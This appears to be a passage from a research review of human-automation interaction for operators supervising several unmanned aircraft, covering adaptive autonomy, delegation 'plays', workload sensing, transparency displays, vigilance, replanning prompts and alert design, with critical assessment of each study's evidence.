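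Changing the autonomy level during the mission improved performance on image analysis and other tasks compared with a constant level, and participants preferred it. But the level went up more often than it came down, so people tended to stay at high levels, where complacency is more likely. In the next experiment, the researchers made the conditions for lowering the level easier to meet. Ruff and Calhoun report that people then spent more time at lower levels and were still faster and more accurate at image analysis than with a constant level.

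In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested whether any change in autonomy level might make people more alert, whatever triggered it. They divided 24 people into two groups, changing the level according to participants' performance in one group and elapsed time in the other. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

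This casts doubt on the earlier explanation but does not refute it. With about 12 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, more than one standard deviation. The autonomy level also changed significantly more often in the group where it depended on performance, so the groups differed in the number of changes as well as their timing.

Ruff and colleagues recommend a yoked design, in which each person in one group triggers changes and a partner in the other group gets the same changes at the same moments. Researchers had already used this design with 36 people on a simple tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control according to brain activity. People performed better when the switches followed their own brain activity. It is unknown whether this also holds for someone supervising several aircraft, who has far more to keep track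 of.

Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared adaptive and adaptable control. Each participant flew some missions with adaptive control, in which the autonomy level for image analysis changed with the participant's performance, and others with adaptable control, in which the participant could change the level at any time in a small window on the screen. Participants noticed slightly more unexpected changes when they controlled the level, but took slightly longer on the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level keeps people involved but adds some work.

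The extra work of changing the level matters most when the operator is busy. If the change takes six seconds and saves three on each image, it saves time overall only from the third image onwards. An operator with a queue of requests may not have six seconds to spare, so adaptable control may go unused when it would help most. A single large button for "give me more help" would take less time to use than a settings window, but would give the operator less say over what the software takes on.

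Participants also chose very different levels. The most extraverted tended to choose management by exception, the highest level, and the less extraverted chose management by consent. An operator who takes over a station mid-shift may therefore inherit settings he or she would not have chosen, which is a reason to list every current level on the handover screen.

### Calling a play

Setting a separate autonomy level for every task on every aircraft is tedious, so delegation interfaces combine these settings into a single instruction. The operator decides when to task the automation and stays in charge of the adaptation (Perceptronics Solutions, 2007).

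The best-known example is Playbook, which Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman named after an American football team's book of rehearsed moves. The operator calls a named play, such as "search this coast", which sets a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it. The software works out the details within that range. An operator in a hurry can leave everything else to the software, while one with more time can also specify aircraft 2 and 3, a minimum height and a finishing time. Each added instruction leaves less for the system to decide, so the operator doesn't need to set the autonomy level separately.

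The display should distinguish what the operator specified from what the software filled in. For example, the software should get the operator's approval before changing aircraft 2's altitude from 3,000 feet if the operator set that altitude, but may change it without approval if the software set it. An operator who cannot tell which is the case will be surprised by the change.

Researchers who developed delegation control for the US Army compared three ways of attacking a target in simulation. With basic tools, the operator armed the laser, pointed it at the target, sent the coordinates to an armed aircraft, switched to that aircraft, armed the missile and fired. A script combined the laser steps. A play reduced the sequence to choosing "prosecute target" and then firing. Plays produced the fastest reactions, the most accurate performance on a second task and the lowest workload ratings.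 The comparison favoured plays because there was one for exactly this task. When no play fits the situation, the operator has to use scripts or tools instead, and may be out of practice with them.

The Army demonstrated the idea at Fort Ord, California, in 2009 under the name DELCON (Delegation Control). One operator controlled a real unmanned helicopter, a real ground vehicle and two simulated aircraft, partly by voice. A second demonstration in 2011 used two real aircraft and two simulated ones, with plays for scouting a route, supporting a convoy and helping troops under fire. In an example of the last play, one aircraft keeps watch and looks for a way out, a second provides a wider picture and a third drops medical supplies. The demonstrations showed that an operator can assign tasks to several different vehicles with one call, but they did not compare plays with another way of controlling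 the same vehicles.

FLEX-IT, an Air Force project, extended the range of control from high-level plays down to flying by stick and throttle. In an intermediate mode called the "noodle", the operator uses the stick to bend a line ahead of the aircraft on the map, and the aircraft follows it. People could usually draw a complex path in less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun report an estimated 90% saving in attention compared with flying the path by hand. Nineteen operators of unmanned aircraft found the overall approach promising. However, pilots and video-game players who used a version for several aircraft in 90-minute sessions thought it needed to be more flexible and easier to use.

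In *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021) distinguish tasking, teaming and swarming as ways of controlling unmanned vehicles. They combined these modes in a planner and tested it with German Air Force pilots. When the modes are mixed, the display also has to show which aircraft an instruction covers, because a pilot may otherwise send a whole team while thinking the order applies to one aircraft.

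### Estimating workload from the body

A busy operator may not think of asking for help, and measured performance falls only after the trouble has started. Physiological signals could give an earlier warning. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic. Others have trained neural networks to detect high workload in people supervising simulated unmanned aircraft and to switch on help in response.

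Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, tested how well such signals track workload when one person supervises many aircraft. Five aerospace students searched for wildfires in a simulator for 30 minutes. The task became harder every ten minutes as the number of aircraft and the size of the search area increased. The system recorded the students' workload but did not adapt to it.

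The EEG measure divided the strength of slow (theta) waves towards the front and centre of the head by the strength of alpha waves at the back, a ratio that tends to rise with workload. The second measure, visual entropy, came from an eye tracker and described how unpredictably the person looked from one aircraft to another:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

Here p(i) is the probability that the person was looking at aircraft i, and p(j|i) is the probability that they looked at aircraft j next. With four aircraft, the entropy is zero if the person always checks them in the same order, and log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, if the person picks the next one at random from the other three.

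Planke and colleagues compared an EEG measure and visual entropy with a count of neglected maintenance jobs, such as dealing with low fuel or poor communications. The correlation with the count was 0.63 for the EEG measure, 0.65 for visual entropy and 0.73 for the two combined, so together they accounted for about half of the variation in neglected jobs.

The growing fleet probably explains part of this agreement. Each aircraft could add up to six points to the count of neglected jobs. More aircraft also give the operator more places to look, so a random scan of eight aircraft has an entropy of about 2.8 bits even if the operator is relaxed. An adaptive system can detect a larger fleet by counting the aircraft, so the sensors would be worth wearing only if they could distinguish a struggling operator from a comfortable one with the same number of aircraft. The experiment did not test this.

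The EEG measure also stayed high when participants rested after the mission. On a standardised scale, it averaged −1.01 during the rest before the mission, 0.19 during the mission's middle phase and 0.15 during the rest afterwards. Planke and colleagues think they may not have enforced the second rest strictly enough. Even so, a system that relied on this measure alone would have offered help to people who had nothing to do.

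Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, described a commercial project of this kind in 2025. Its FARSIGHT interface is meant to adjust the timing and content of information according to how urgent it is and how much the operator can take in at that moment. The company has been developing algorithms that estimate workload, fatigue and situation awareness from eye trackers, heart-rate monitors and similar sensors. It says it has tested the interface in virtual reality and a desktop simulation, but gives no results.

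Delaying messages is less intrusive than taking over a task, but it can also mislead the operator. An operator who hears nothing about aircraft 4 may conclude that nothing has happened, when the software is holding back a report until the workload drops. A small count of waiting messages beside each aircraft would prevent this misunderstanding without interrupting the operator.

### An assistant that takes over tasks

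The Munich researchers Yannick Brand and Axel Schulte built a system that can take over work as well as filter information. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes it as an artificial member of a military helicopter crew. One pilot flies while the commander plans the mission and directs several unmanned aircraft from the cockpit. The software works out what each pilot is doing from eye movements, control inputs and speech. It compares this with the tasks the mission plan requires and predicts when too many demanding tasks will coincide.

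The software can check whether to intervene when a task is neglected, a peak in workload is predicted or a critical event occurs. It does nothing if the crew are already dealing with the problem. If they are not but have the capacity to, it alerts them with a message. If the extra task would overload them, it makes the job easier, for example by offering a one-button solution or raising the level of automation. It takes over the task only when the crew cannot cope and the risk is high.

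In one simulated mission, the commander was busy with one unmanned aircraft and forgot to send another to scout the next part of the helicopter's route. The software predicted a workload peak and had the mission planner propose the missing task. Because the task was urgent, the software then accepted the proposal itself. The commander rated this as very helpful. But the proposal box, which normally waits for an answer, had in effect switched from management by consent to Automatic while it was on the screen. A commander about to refuse the proposal could have been badly surprised.

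The system uses a synthetic voice to announce the tasks it takes over and keeps a list of them on a cockpit display. The crews later rated 45 of its interventions. They found 87% useful and considered the type of help appropriate in 93%, but they clearly understood what type of help they were getting in only 78%. They felt they had enough time to solve the problem in 67%.

Brand and Schulte report that the assistant software saved the helicopter several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. Such help is worth a moment's confusion. However, their study had no comparison without the assistant, and it could not show whether crews who used it for months would start relying on it to lower the landing gear.

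They propose announcing changes in the division of work beforehand. Their system already forecasts workload, so if it predicts a peak in two minutes, it can display a message while the crew still have time to read it, such as "Busy period at 14:20. I will assign the next scouting task unless you do." The crew can then assign the task early, refuse the help or let the change happen. A sudden missile launch allows no such warning, so for emergencies the crew would have to agree the rules before take-off, as in a PACT contract, and read the explanation afterwards.

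A cautious system with physiological triggers could act only when its estimate of the operator's state is fairly certain, and change only parts of the display the operator has no reason to be watching. This reduces surprise but also rules out much of the most useful help. None of these experiments varied only the announcement of a level change, so designers still have to judge how much warning is enough.

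## Experiments on displaying the system's plans and reasons

Announcing a change of autonomy level tells operators which tasks are theirs. To judge whether the software is doing its own tasks well, they also need to see some of its plans and reasons. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and her colleagues published through the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014, is the most widely used guide to what such a display should contain. It sets out what the display should show to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

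In this invented example, four aircraft are searching a coast when someone reports a drifting boat, and the software proposes sending aircraft 2.

| SAT level | What the display adds | What the operator can now judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Goals and actions | "Send aircraft 2 to the drifting boat", with the new route on the map | Whether the software has the right boat and a safe route |
| 2, Reasoning | Aircraft 4 is nearer but short of fuel; aircraft 2 is the nearest with enough | Whether the software has overlooked something, such as a weak camera on aircraft 2 |
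| 3, Predictions and uncertainty | Arrival in six to nine minutes, depending on the wind; 5 km of coast still unsearched at nightfall | Whether reaching the boat is worth the delay to the search |

Each SAT level includes the ones below it. SAT levels are separate from autonomy levels, because software can show all three levels or only the first, whether it waits for approval or acts by itself.

### Judging the software's proposals

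Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which software proposes a plan and a person accepts or rejects it. Some proposals are deliberately wrong, so experimenters can count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe two similar experiments in which people defended a military base with unmanned air, land and sea vehicles. The software proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and participants had to choose the best one. They also describe a design that compared three displays, one for each SAT level.

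Two of the best-known experiments are by Mercado and colleagues (2016) and by Stowers and colleagues. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that in both, more transparency led to more accurate decisions and higher ratings of trust and usability, without slowing decisions or increasing workload. Some of the displays also showed what the software was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, and this could help people correctly accept its recommendations more often. However, van de Merwe and colleagues found slower responses with more transparency in one experiment with several unmanned vehicles.

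Tatasciore and colleagues report that greater transparency made participants in an experiment by Bhaskara, Loft and colleagues (2021) more inclined to agree with the software, less likely to reject wrong advice and worse overall at telling good advice from bad. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite the same experiment but report that accuracy did not fall in any study they reviewed. The two accounts may be based on different comparisons within the experiment, so it is weak evidence on whether transparency reduces accuracy.

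Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has since used this kind of task several times. In the 2024 experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing which of two vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The importance of each factor changed from mission to mission, and conditions such as rain could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. Software called the Recommender proposed one vehicle, and participants had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The proposal was wrong in a quarter of the missions because the Recommender had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect.

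The low-transparency display showed how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. The high-transparency display added bar charts of the vehicles' scores, with a symbol above the bar for each condition that the Recommender had included. If it had missed the rain, the rain symbol was absent, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. These are the averages for the 64 participants who received no other help:

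| Average result | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

Nearly all the improvement came from people accepting more good proposals. At these rates, out of 100 proposals, 25 of them wrong, people using the better display would accept four or five more of the good ones but still approve about seven of the wrong ones. Lack of time is unlikely to explain these wrong approvals, because people typically made correct decisions in less than half of the 25 seconds allowed.

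In 20 practice missions without advice, the same participants chose the right vehicle 84% of the time. With advice, they chose correctly about 82% of the time at low transparency and 87% at high transparency, based on the rates in the table. Although the practice was too short for a precise comparison, the results suggest that advice without reasons made people faster but no more accurate.

An earlier paper from the group, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, helps explain why people still accept wrong proposals. Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the software was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. People probably examine the reasons less closely when the software is usually right, which is a problem because developers will want to give such software the most authority.

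### Confidence labels and optional explanations

If people don't check every proposal, the software could flag the ones to check. The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate.

The labels made no difference to overall accuracy. When the Recommender was highly confident, people accepted more of its correct proposals (91%, compared with 87% when it was somewhat confident) but rejected fewer of its wrong ones (64%, compared with 74%). They agreed more readily but were no better at telling correct proposals from wrong ones. Even when the reasons were also shown, people were still most likely to accept a wrong proposal when the Recommender was highly confident.

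Loft's group then let people choose how much explanation to see, expecting them to study information more carefully if they had asked for it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. The fuller display appeared without delay, but participants chose it for only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and about one in five never chose it.

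In the first experiment, people asked for more explanation on missions they considered difficult, but not on missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. In both experiments, their decisions were no more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see than when the display was fixed. The first result is a reason to show the evidence for a serious decision by default, since an operator who finds the decision easy may not press a button to see it.

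The test was not ideal, because even the fixed high-transparency display did not significantly improve overall accuracy. In the first experiment, participants had six seconds to study the mission before the advice appeared, and Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that this preview reduced the benefit of explaining the advice. If so, QinetiQ's practice of sending evidence before a request may provide some of the same benefit as an explanation.

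Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, higher transparency increased correct acceptances, trust and usability, and reduced decision time and workload. It also made people more inclined to agree with the software and did not reliably improve correct rejections. All six experiments used the same vehicle-choice task or a very similar one, in which people judge one proposal at a time, so they are good evidence about only that kind of decision. A supervisor of four aircraft may have several explanations to read at once.

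### Explanations from several drones

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this problem with DroneResponse, the emergency-response system for small drones. In their first design, a text box explained each change a drone made by itself, such as flying lower and slower because of mist. They showed recordings to 26 students, and 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at once.

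The researchers therefore moved a brief note to the map, beside the drone, to describe the event and the drone's response. The detailed box, which now included camera pictures as evidence, appeared only when the software's confidence in its decision was low.

To test the new design, they analysed answers from 78 online crowd workers, who each watched one of five 90-second recordings of a four-drone search. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. When two events happened together, 64% of the crowd workers who saw the brief notes understood both, compared with 48% of those who saw the detailed boxes. With about 16 people per recording, this is a difference of only two or three people, so it is weak evidence at best.

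People often failed to notice when a drone was wrong. In one recording, a drone started tracking an object that its software had mistaken for a person. Most of the crowd workers (87.5%) knew what the drone was doing, but on average they answered only 23% of the questions about the situation correctly, compared with 62.5% for a recording in which a drone correctly reported mist. Even among the seven experienced viewers, five believed that the drone had found a person. In another recording, a drone reported mist on a clear day, and only two of the seven noticed the mistake.

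Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their study cannot show this because every recording included explanations. Viewers might have believed in the imaginary person just as readily if the drone had started circling without any message.

The camera video was the best way to catch these mistakes. With one event, more than 80% of the crowd workers checked the video or said they wanted to, but with two events, only about 20% looked at both videos. An operator can read two short messages in a few seconds, but checking whether they are true takes longer.

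Explaining only the uncertain decisions can also leave confident errors unexplained. The software reported the false mist with high confidence, so viewers got the brief note and no box of evidence. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend ranking explanations by possible consequences as well as uncertainty, and limiting them to four pieces of information. Under that ranking, the display would always show the picture that prompted a drone to abandon its search and follow a person, however confident the software was.

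### Timelines

A timeline can show what the whole fleet will do next, which explanations of single decisions don't. It usually gives each aircraft a row and marks its upcoming tasks along it. In terms of the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, a timeline shows goals, actions and predictions, but few of the reasons behind them.

Ruff and Calhoun describe a series of US Air Force experiments on how to draw timelines. Participants read horizontal and vertical timelines equally well, though most preferred horizontal. They answered questions best, especially those about planning, when the timeline slid past a fixed line marking the present.

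The researchers then built a working timeline into a simulated control station for four aircraft. Coloured bars showed each aircraft's schedule, and the operator could assign a surveillance mission by dragging it onto a bar. Participants performed better with the timeline on all 12 types of task, and significantly better on eight. They also improved on tasks that used other windows, which suggests that the timeline freed some of their attention.

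This is the strongest result for any timeline in this literature, but the timeline was also a set of controls. Without it, participants had to do the same work through several windows, so some of the improvement may come from quicker controls rather than better awareness. The missions were also fairly simple, with one aircraft each and few deadlines.

A timeline can do harm, as it did in the MIT scheduling experiments, where operators kept rearranging their plans to avoid clashes that might not happen. The timeline showed predictions but not their uncertainty, so it left out half of SAT level 3. Fading forecasts as they get further into the future would be a simple remedy, though the MIT group did not test it.

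The Air Force researchers then designed a timeline for urgent targets, with three levels of help. The first showed deadlines, the second added recommended times for each step, and the third also recommended an aircraft. They had not finished testing it when Ruff and Calhoun reported on the work in 2013.

### How consistent the benefits are

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, about half of them military. They grouped the experiments by what the participants had to do.

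| Participant's role | Experiments | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to proposals | 6 | More accurate decisions in three, no effect in one; mixed effects on speed | No change found | Measured in only one, with mixed results |
| Supervising and intervening | 5 | Mostly better | Mostly lower, but higher in one | Better or unchanged |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Hardly measured | Mixed | Mixed |

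The second row contains some encouraging evidence about unmanned aircraft. When the display showed each aircraft's past, present and planned flight path, or the aircraft stated in plain language what it could do, participants had better awareness, had a lower workload and found more of the objects they were searching for.

The table makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. Only five of the 17 experiments measured awareness, workload and performance together, and 12 used students or other people without relevant expertise. The number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. Different measures of awareness can also give different results. In one experiment, awareness improved on SAGAT but not on SART. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the results statistically because the papers reported them too differently.

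*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a large benefit to accuracy and a medium benefit to speed, along with better situation awareness and more dependence on the automation. Together with the 2022 review, these findings make it fairly safe to expect some benefit from transparency when an operator has to judge a proposal. It is still uncertain whether transparency helps someone who only monitors.

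### Clutter and unearned trust

Two experiments in the 2022 review found a higher workload with explanations. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, and in the other they had more text to read. The remaining studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction. The students in the 2024 experiment decided faster with the fuller display, despite critics' concern that explanations will fill the screen and slow the operator down.

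*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) may help explain why the results differ. The study tested 142 students on a version of the vehicle-choice task with three amounts of information. Correct decisions took an average of 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with charts of each vehicle's final scores, and 15.7 seconds when the charts also showed how the software had calculated the scores.

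The fullest display thus slowed participants much less than the intermediate one, and they rated its workload lower. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to its simple symbols. Another possible reason is that people who saw only the final scores had to redo the calculation to check them. Either way, the amount of information on a display is a poor guide to how long it takes to use. The drone recordings suggest that clutter becomes a problem when several explanations appear at once, a situation that none of the vehicle-choice experiments tested.

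The concern about trust is better supported. In both the Sargent meta-analysis and the pooled Australian experiments, people relied more on software that explained itself. This is often good, because rejecting sound advice is also a mistake. In the 2024 experiment, greater transparency prevented many of these rejections without leading people to approve more wrong proposals.

The harm from approving a bad plan depends on the decision. For a search route, approving more good plans quickly is useful, and the operator can usually reverse a bad one. For weapon release, the mistake to prevent is approving the wrong target, and the experiments give little reason to think that explanations alone will prevent it. A display that shows the software's reasons should therefore also show evidence from another source, such as a picture from a second aircraft, because those reasons may contain the same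 mistake as the plan.

### Varying transparency and autonomy together

No published experiment appears to have compared several degrees of transparency at several autonomy levels while one person supervised several aircraft. Gegoff and colleagues came closest. Their participants completed one block of missions with a recommendation (roughly PACT's Advisory level) and one without (roughly its Commanded level).

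Participants chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with a recommendation and 85% of the time without one. The extra information significantly improved accuracy only when there was also a recommendation. However, the effect of the information did not differ significantly between the two blocks (p = 0.28), so the apparent difference in its effect may be due to chance.

Gegoff and colleagues had expected people to examine the information more closely when they had no recommendation to rely on. Participants spotted wrong information 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% of the time with them, a difference too small to justify withholding recommendations. The experiment did not test management by exception, because the software never acted by itself.

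Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments with licensed nuclear operators covered a wider range of automation. In the first two, displays that showed what automated components were doing sped up responses and lowered workload. In the third, software started up the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities. Operators with these screens noticed fewer deviations than those without them. Transparency may be less useful with more autonomous software, but moving the information from the main displays to separate screens could explain the result by itself.

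*Information vs situation*, a study of self-driving cars, also examined both factors. It varied how much the car told people and measured how much autonomy they gave it, so the researchers did not control autonomy.

DroneResponse would suit the missing experiment. Agrawal and colleagues explain that a drone with low autonomy asks for confirmation before it tracks a possible victim, while one with higher autonomy starts tracking by itself. Researchers could give both kinds of drone the same false sightings, with and without showing operators the camera pictures, and count how many of them the operators catch. The pictures might help less when the drone has already started tracking, because the operator doesn't have to confirm anything and may never look at them.

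## Experiments on holding and recovering the operator's attention

Plans, reasons and camera pictures only help an operator who is looking at them. On a long mission, hours can pass without the software requiring any input, and the operator's vigilance, the sustained readiness to notice rare events, tends to decline. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes two explanations. Hancock blames the displays in typical laboratory tasks, which bore people and give them little sense of control, and which real control stations need not copy. Warm and his colleagues think that even a good display cannot prevent the decline, because automation increasingly leaves the operator watching rather than acting. Better screens could solve much of the problem if Hancock is right, but if Warm and his colleagues are right, designers also have to give operators something to do or find a way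 to regain their attention.

### Long, quiet missions

In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) kept people at a simulated control station at MIT for four hours with almost nothing to do. Each person supervised three aircraft and a boat, which searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one target appeared each hour. The software planned the routes and asked the operator to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, magazines, phones and a second screen for the internet, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card.

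Software failures spoiled the data from nine of the 39 participants. Hart judged from video that the other 30 gave the display their full attention 34% of the time, divided their attention (for instance, by eating while they watched) 22% of the time, and ignored the display 44% of the time. Full attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

The required tasks took up 1.9% of the session, but people spent 11.4% of it using the controls. They spent the extra time ordering additional searches and reopening plans that nobody had asked them to review. All three groups were about equally busy, regardless of how often the software prompted them.

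The effect of attention on performance is less clear. People who paid more attention tended to find and destroy targets sooner, but the correlation was modest (0.37, p = 0.056). The best performer gave the display her full attention 75% of the time. The second-best spent about two hours in a heated political debate with a neighbour. He looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour and finished with almost the same score. Two others in the top eight were distracted for about 70% of the session.

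MIT News reported the findings as a sign that distractions may help people stay alert. This is possible, but Hart did not assign anyone to be distracted, and the scores depended on only four targets, two of them hostile. Someone who seldom looks can do well on so few events by luck. Looking back every 86 seconds, as the debater did, was also often enough for a slow mission in which a vehicle needed an hour to cross the map, but it would miss most 30-second veto windows.

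Hart also compared the quiet sessions with an earlier ten-minute experiment on the same simulator, in which people were busy for 30% to 70% of the time. The quiet sessions produced both the best and the worst scores. More than a third of the participants destroyed every hostile target, which nobody managed in the busier experiment, but five destroyed none. Hart concludes that low workload does not necessarily harm performance, contrary to the Yerkes-Dodson law, which predicts that performance peaks at a moderate level of demand. The comparison is rough, because destroying two targets in four hours is a different task from destroying five in ten minutes. For anyone staffing a control station, the wide spread in scores is probably more worrying than the average, because it is hard to predict who will stop paying attention.

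Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues later published the experiment as a journal article, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, so the thesis and the article count as one piece of evidence.

### Chimes against boredom

The debater's success suggested that a system could prompt other operators to look back in the same way. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, tried this with nine MIT students. Each did two four-hour sessions, one with chimes in their headphones. The chimes became more and less frequent in a regular cycle and were unrelated to events in the mission.

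The chimes made no significant difference to performance or attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some participants found it confusing to hear a call for attention when they were already working. However, there was little boredom for the chimes to relieve. The students were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in Hart's experiment, and most scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored.

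Mkrtchyan and colleagues see some promise in the results of the most distracted participant. His attention rose and fell with the chimes, and he scored above the group's average in the session with them and below it in the session without. This is very weak evidence, because looking for such a pattern in nine people gives about a 37% chance of finding at least one "significant" case by luck. He also scored lower with the chimes than without them, although the session with chimes was his first and he may have improved with practice.

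The students watched less closely in their second session. Several said they now knew the interface and needed less monitoring to feel that the mission was on track. Experienced operators have had far longer to get used to their interface, so experiments with newcomers probably underestimate how much attention drifts in regular work.

### How often to ask for a review

Asking the operator to review the plan gives them a reason to look, which a chime alone does not, but the review takes time. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, measured this time in the busier experiment that Hart later used for comparison. The software prompted 33 people every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. When it had a schedule it rated better than the current one, a button turned green and a sound played. The operator could then compare the two schedules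 and accept, reject or edit the new one.

Rapid replanning raised workload and reduced overall system performance. In a hypothetical case where each comparison takes 15 seconds, a prompt every 30 seconds would take up half the operator's time, while one every 120 seconds would take up an eighth. At the faster rate, the added work of identifying targets and approving weapons could easily keep the operator busy more than 70% of the time, the level at which performance tends to drop.

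Hart reports that performance was best with an interval of 45 seconds. When the interval was 120 seconds, even people who consistently answered the prompts also opened the comparison at other times because they did not want to wait.

People who followed the prompts performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them. Those who were coping well may have had more time to answer, so it does not follow that operators should do as the software asks. About 35% of participants said the planner frustrated them, which may also explain why some stopped responding.

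Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial to set the interval between prompts to replan, from one second to six minutes, or to turn the prompts off. They used it in 62% of the sessions, but the starting value had a strong influence. The median interval was 30 seconds in sessions that started at 30, 45 seconds in those that started at 45, and 93 seconds in those that started at 120. Starting with frequent prompts also led to significantly worse system performance, even though operators could have slowed them down at any time. Designers therefore still need to choose a good default when operators can adjust the interval. It should probably be fairly long, since people seem willing to ask for a new plan sooner if they want one.

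None of these experiments set the interval at a value between two and ten minutes. Some people found two minutes too long on a busy mission, while ten minutes made no difference to how busy people were on a quiet one. A designer could also leave the timing alone and have the software interrupt only for larger improvements, since swapping two search tasks to save four seconds is seldom worth the operator's attention.

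### Fault indicators

Software can also alert the operator only when something goes wrong. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, developed such alerts with five experienced military operators who monitored the health of several simulated aircraft. At first, the operators compared 13 readings for each aircraft with a printed checklist, one aircraft at a time. They also had to keep track of the stage of flight, because the normal values changed with it.

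The main improvement was a two-stage indicator beside each reading. It showed a warning when the reading was 5% outside its normal range, then a fault if the problem became serious. Later versions replaced the rows of readings with a single icon for each aircraft on the map and added graphs of readings over time.

| Display | Aircraft monitored | Time to check one aircraft | Time to find the source of a fault |
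|---|---|---|---|
| Printed checklist, one aircraft on screen at a time | 5 | 5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Warning and fault indicators, all aircraft on screen | 5, then 10 | 2 minutes | No improvement |
| One icon per aircraft on the map | 15 to 17 | About 2 minutes | No improvement |
| Graphs of past readings added | Up to 10 | About 2 minutes | Under 5 minutes in 95% of cases |

Operators noticed most faults at a late stage with the checklist but early with the indicators, after an average of five seconds. Adding the map icons and an alert for aircraft that left their planned route cut detection time from three minutes to five seconds.

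The effect of the two-stage indicators is hard to isolate because Porat and colleagues introduced them together with the change that put all the aircraft on screen at once. The same five people also tested every version, at least a month apart, so they had more practice each time. But practice can hardly explain a drop from three minutes to five seconds, so the evidence for the route alert is stronger than one would expect from five participants.

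These indicators work only for readings with a known normal range. An aircraft whose camera is pointing at the wrong building would show no fault. Being able to monitor 15 healthy aircraft also does not mean that one person can run missions with them. In the next study, ten experienced operators used three aircraft to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, and seven of them gave up before the end. When operators later had four video feeds, some stopped watching one feed altogether.

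### Touch alerts

Operators may miss a new light on a crowded screen, and a new sound has to compete with the radio. In a 2007 MIT experiment, a continuous sound for aircraft drifting off course seems to have drowned out the beeps for late arrivals. Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008), in *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, delivered both alerts by touch instead. Twelve people, most of them from the same laboratory, supervised four simulated aircraft while listening for a code word on the radio. A wristband vibrated when an aircraft drifted off course, and an inflatable vest pressed on the body when one would be late.

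Each person tried two versions. In the continuous version, the wristband buzzed throughout the session, more strongly as the aircraft drifted further, and the vest stayed inflated until the operator dealt with the late arrival. In the threshold version, each device gave one short signal when the problem reached a set limit.

People corrected course deviations about 2.5 seconds faster with continuous alerts and late arrivals about 1.7 seconds faster with threshold alerts. Donmez and colleagues conclude that continuous alerts suit gradual problems and short alerts suit single events.

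The result for late arrivals is doubtful because it leaves out five responses that took between 34 and 42 seconds. Four of these followed the short signal, and by a rough calculation, including all five would cancel the short signal's advantage. There were reasons to exclude them, since one participant could barely feel the vest and on another occasion it inflated too slowly. But a two-second squeeze that is not repeated is easy to miss, which is a serious drawback in an alert.

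Most participants preferred the short signal from the wristband, although they reacted more slowly to it. Several suggested a compromise in which the wristband stays still until the aircraft has drifted a certain distance, then buzzes harder as the drift grows. Some admitted they waited to feel a signal before looking at the screen. This saves effort while the alerts work, but an operator who relies on them has no reason to look when a sensor or wristband fails.

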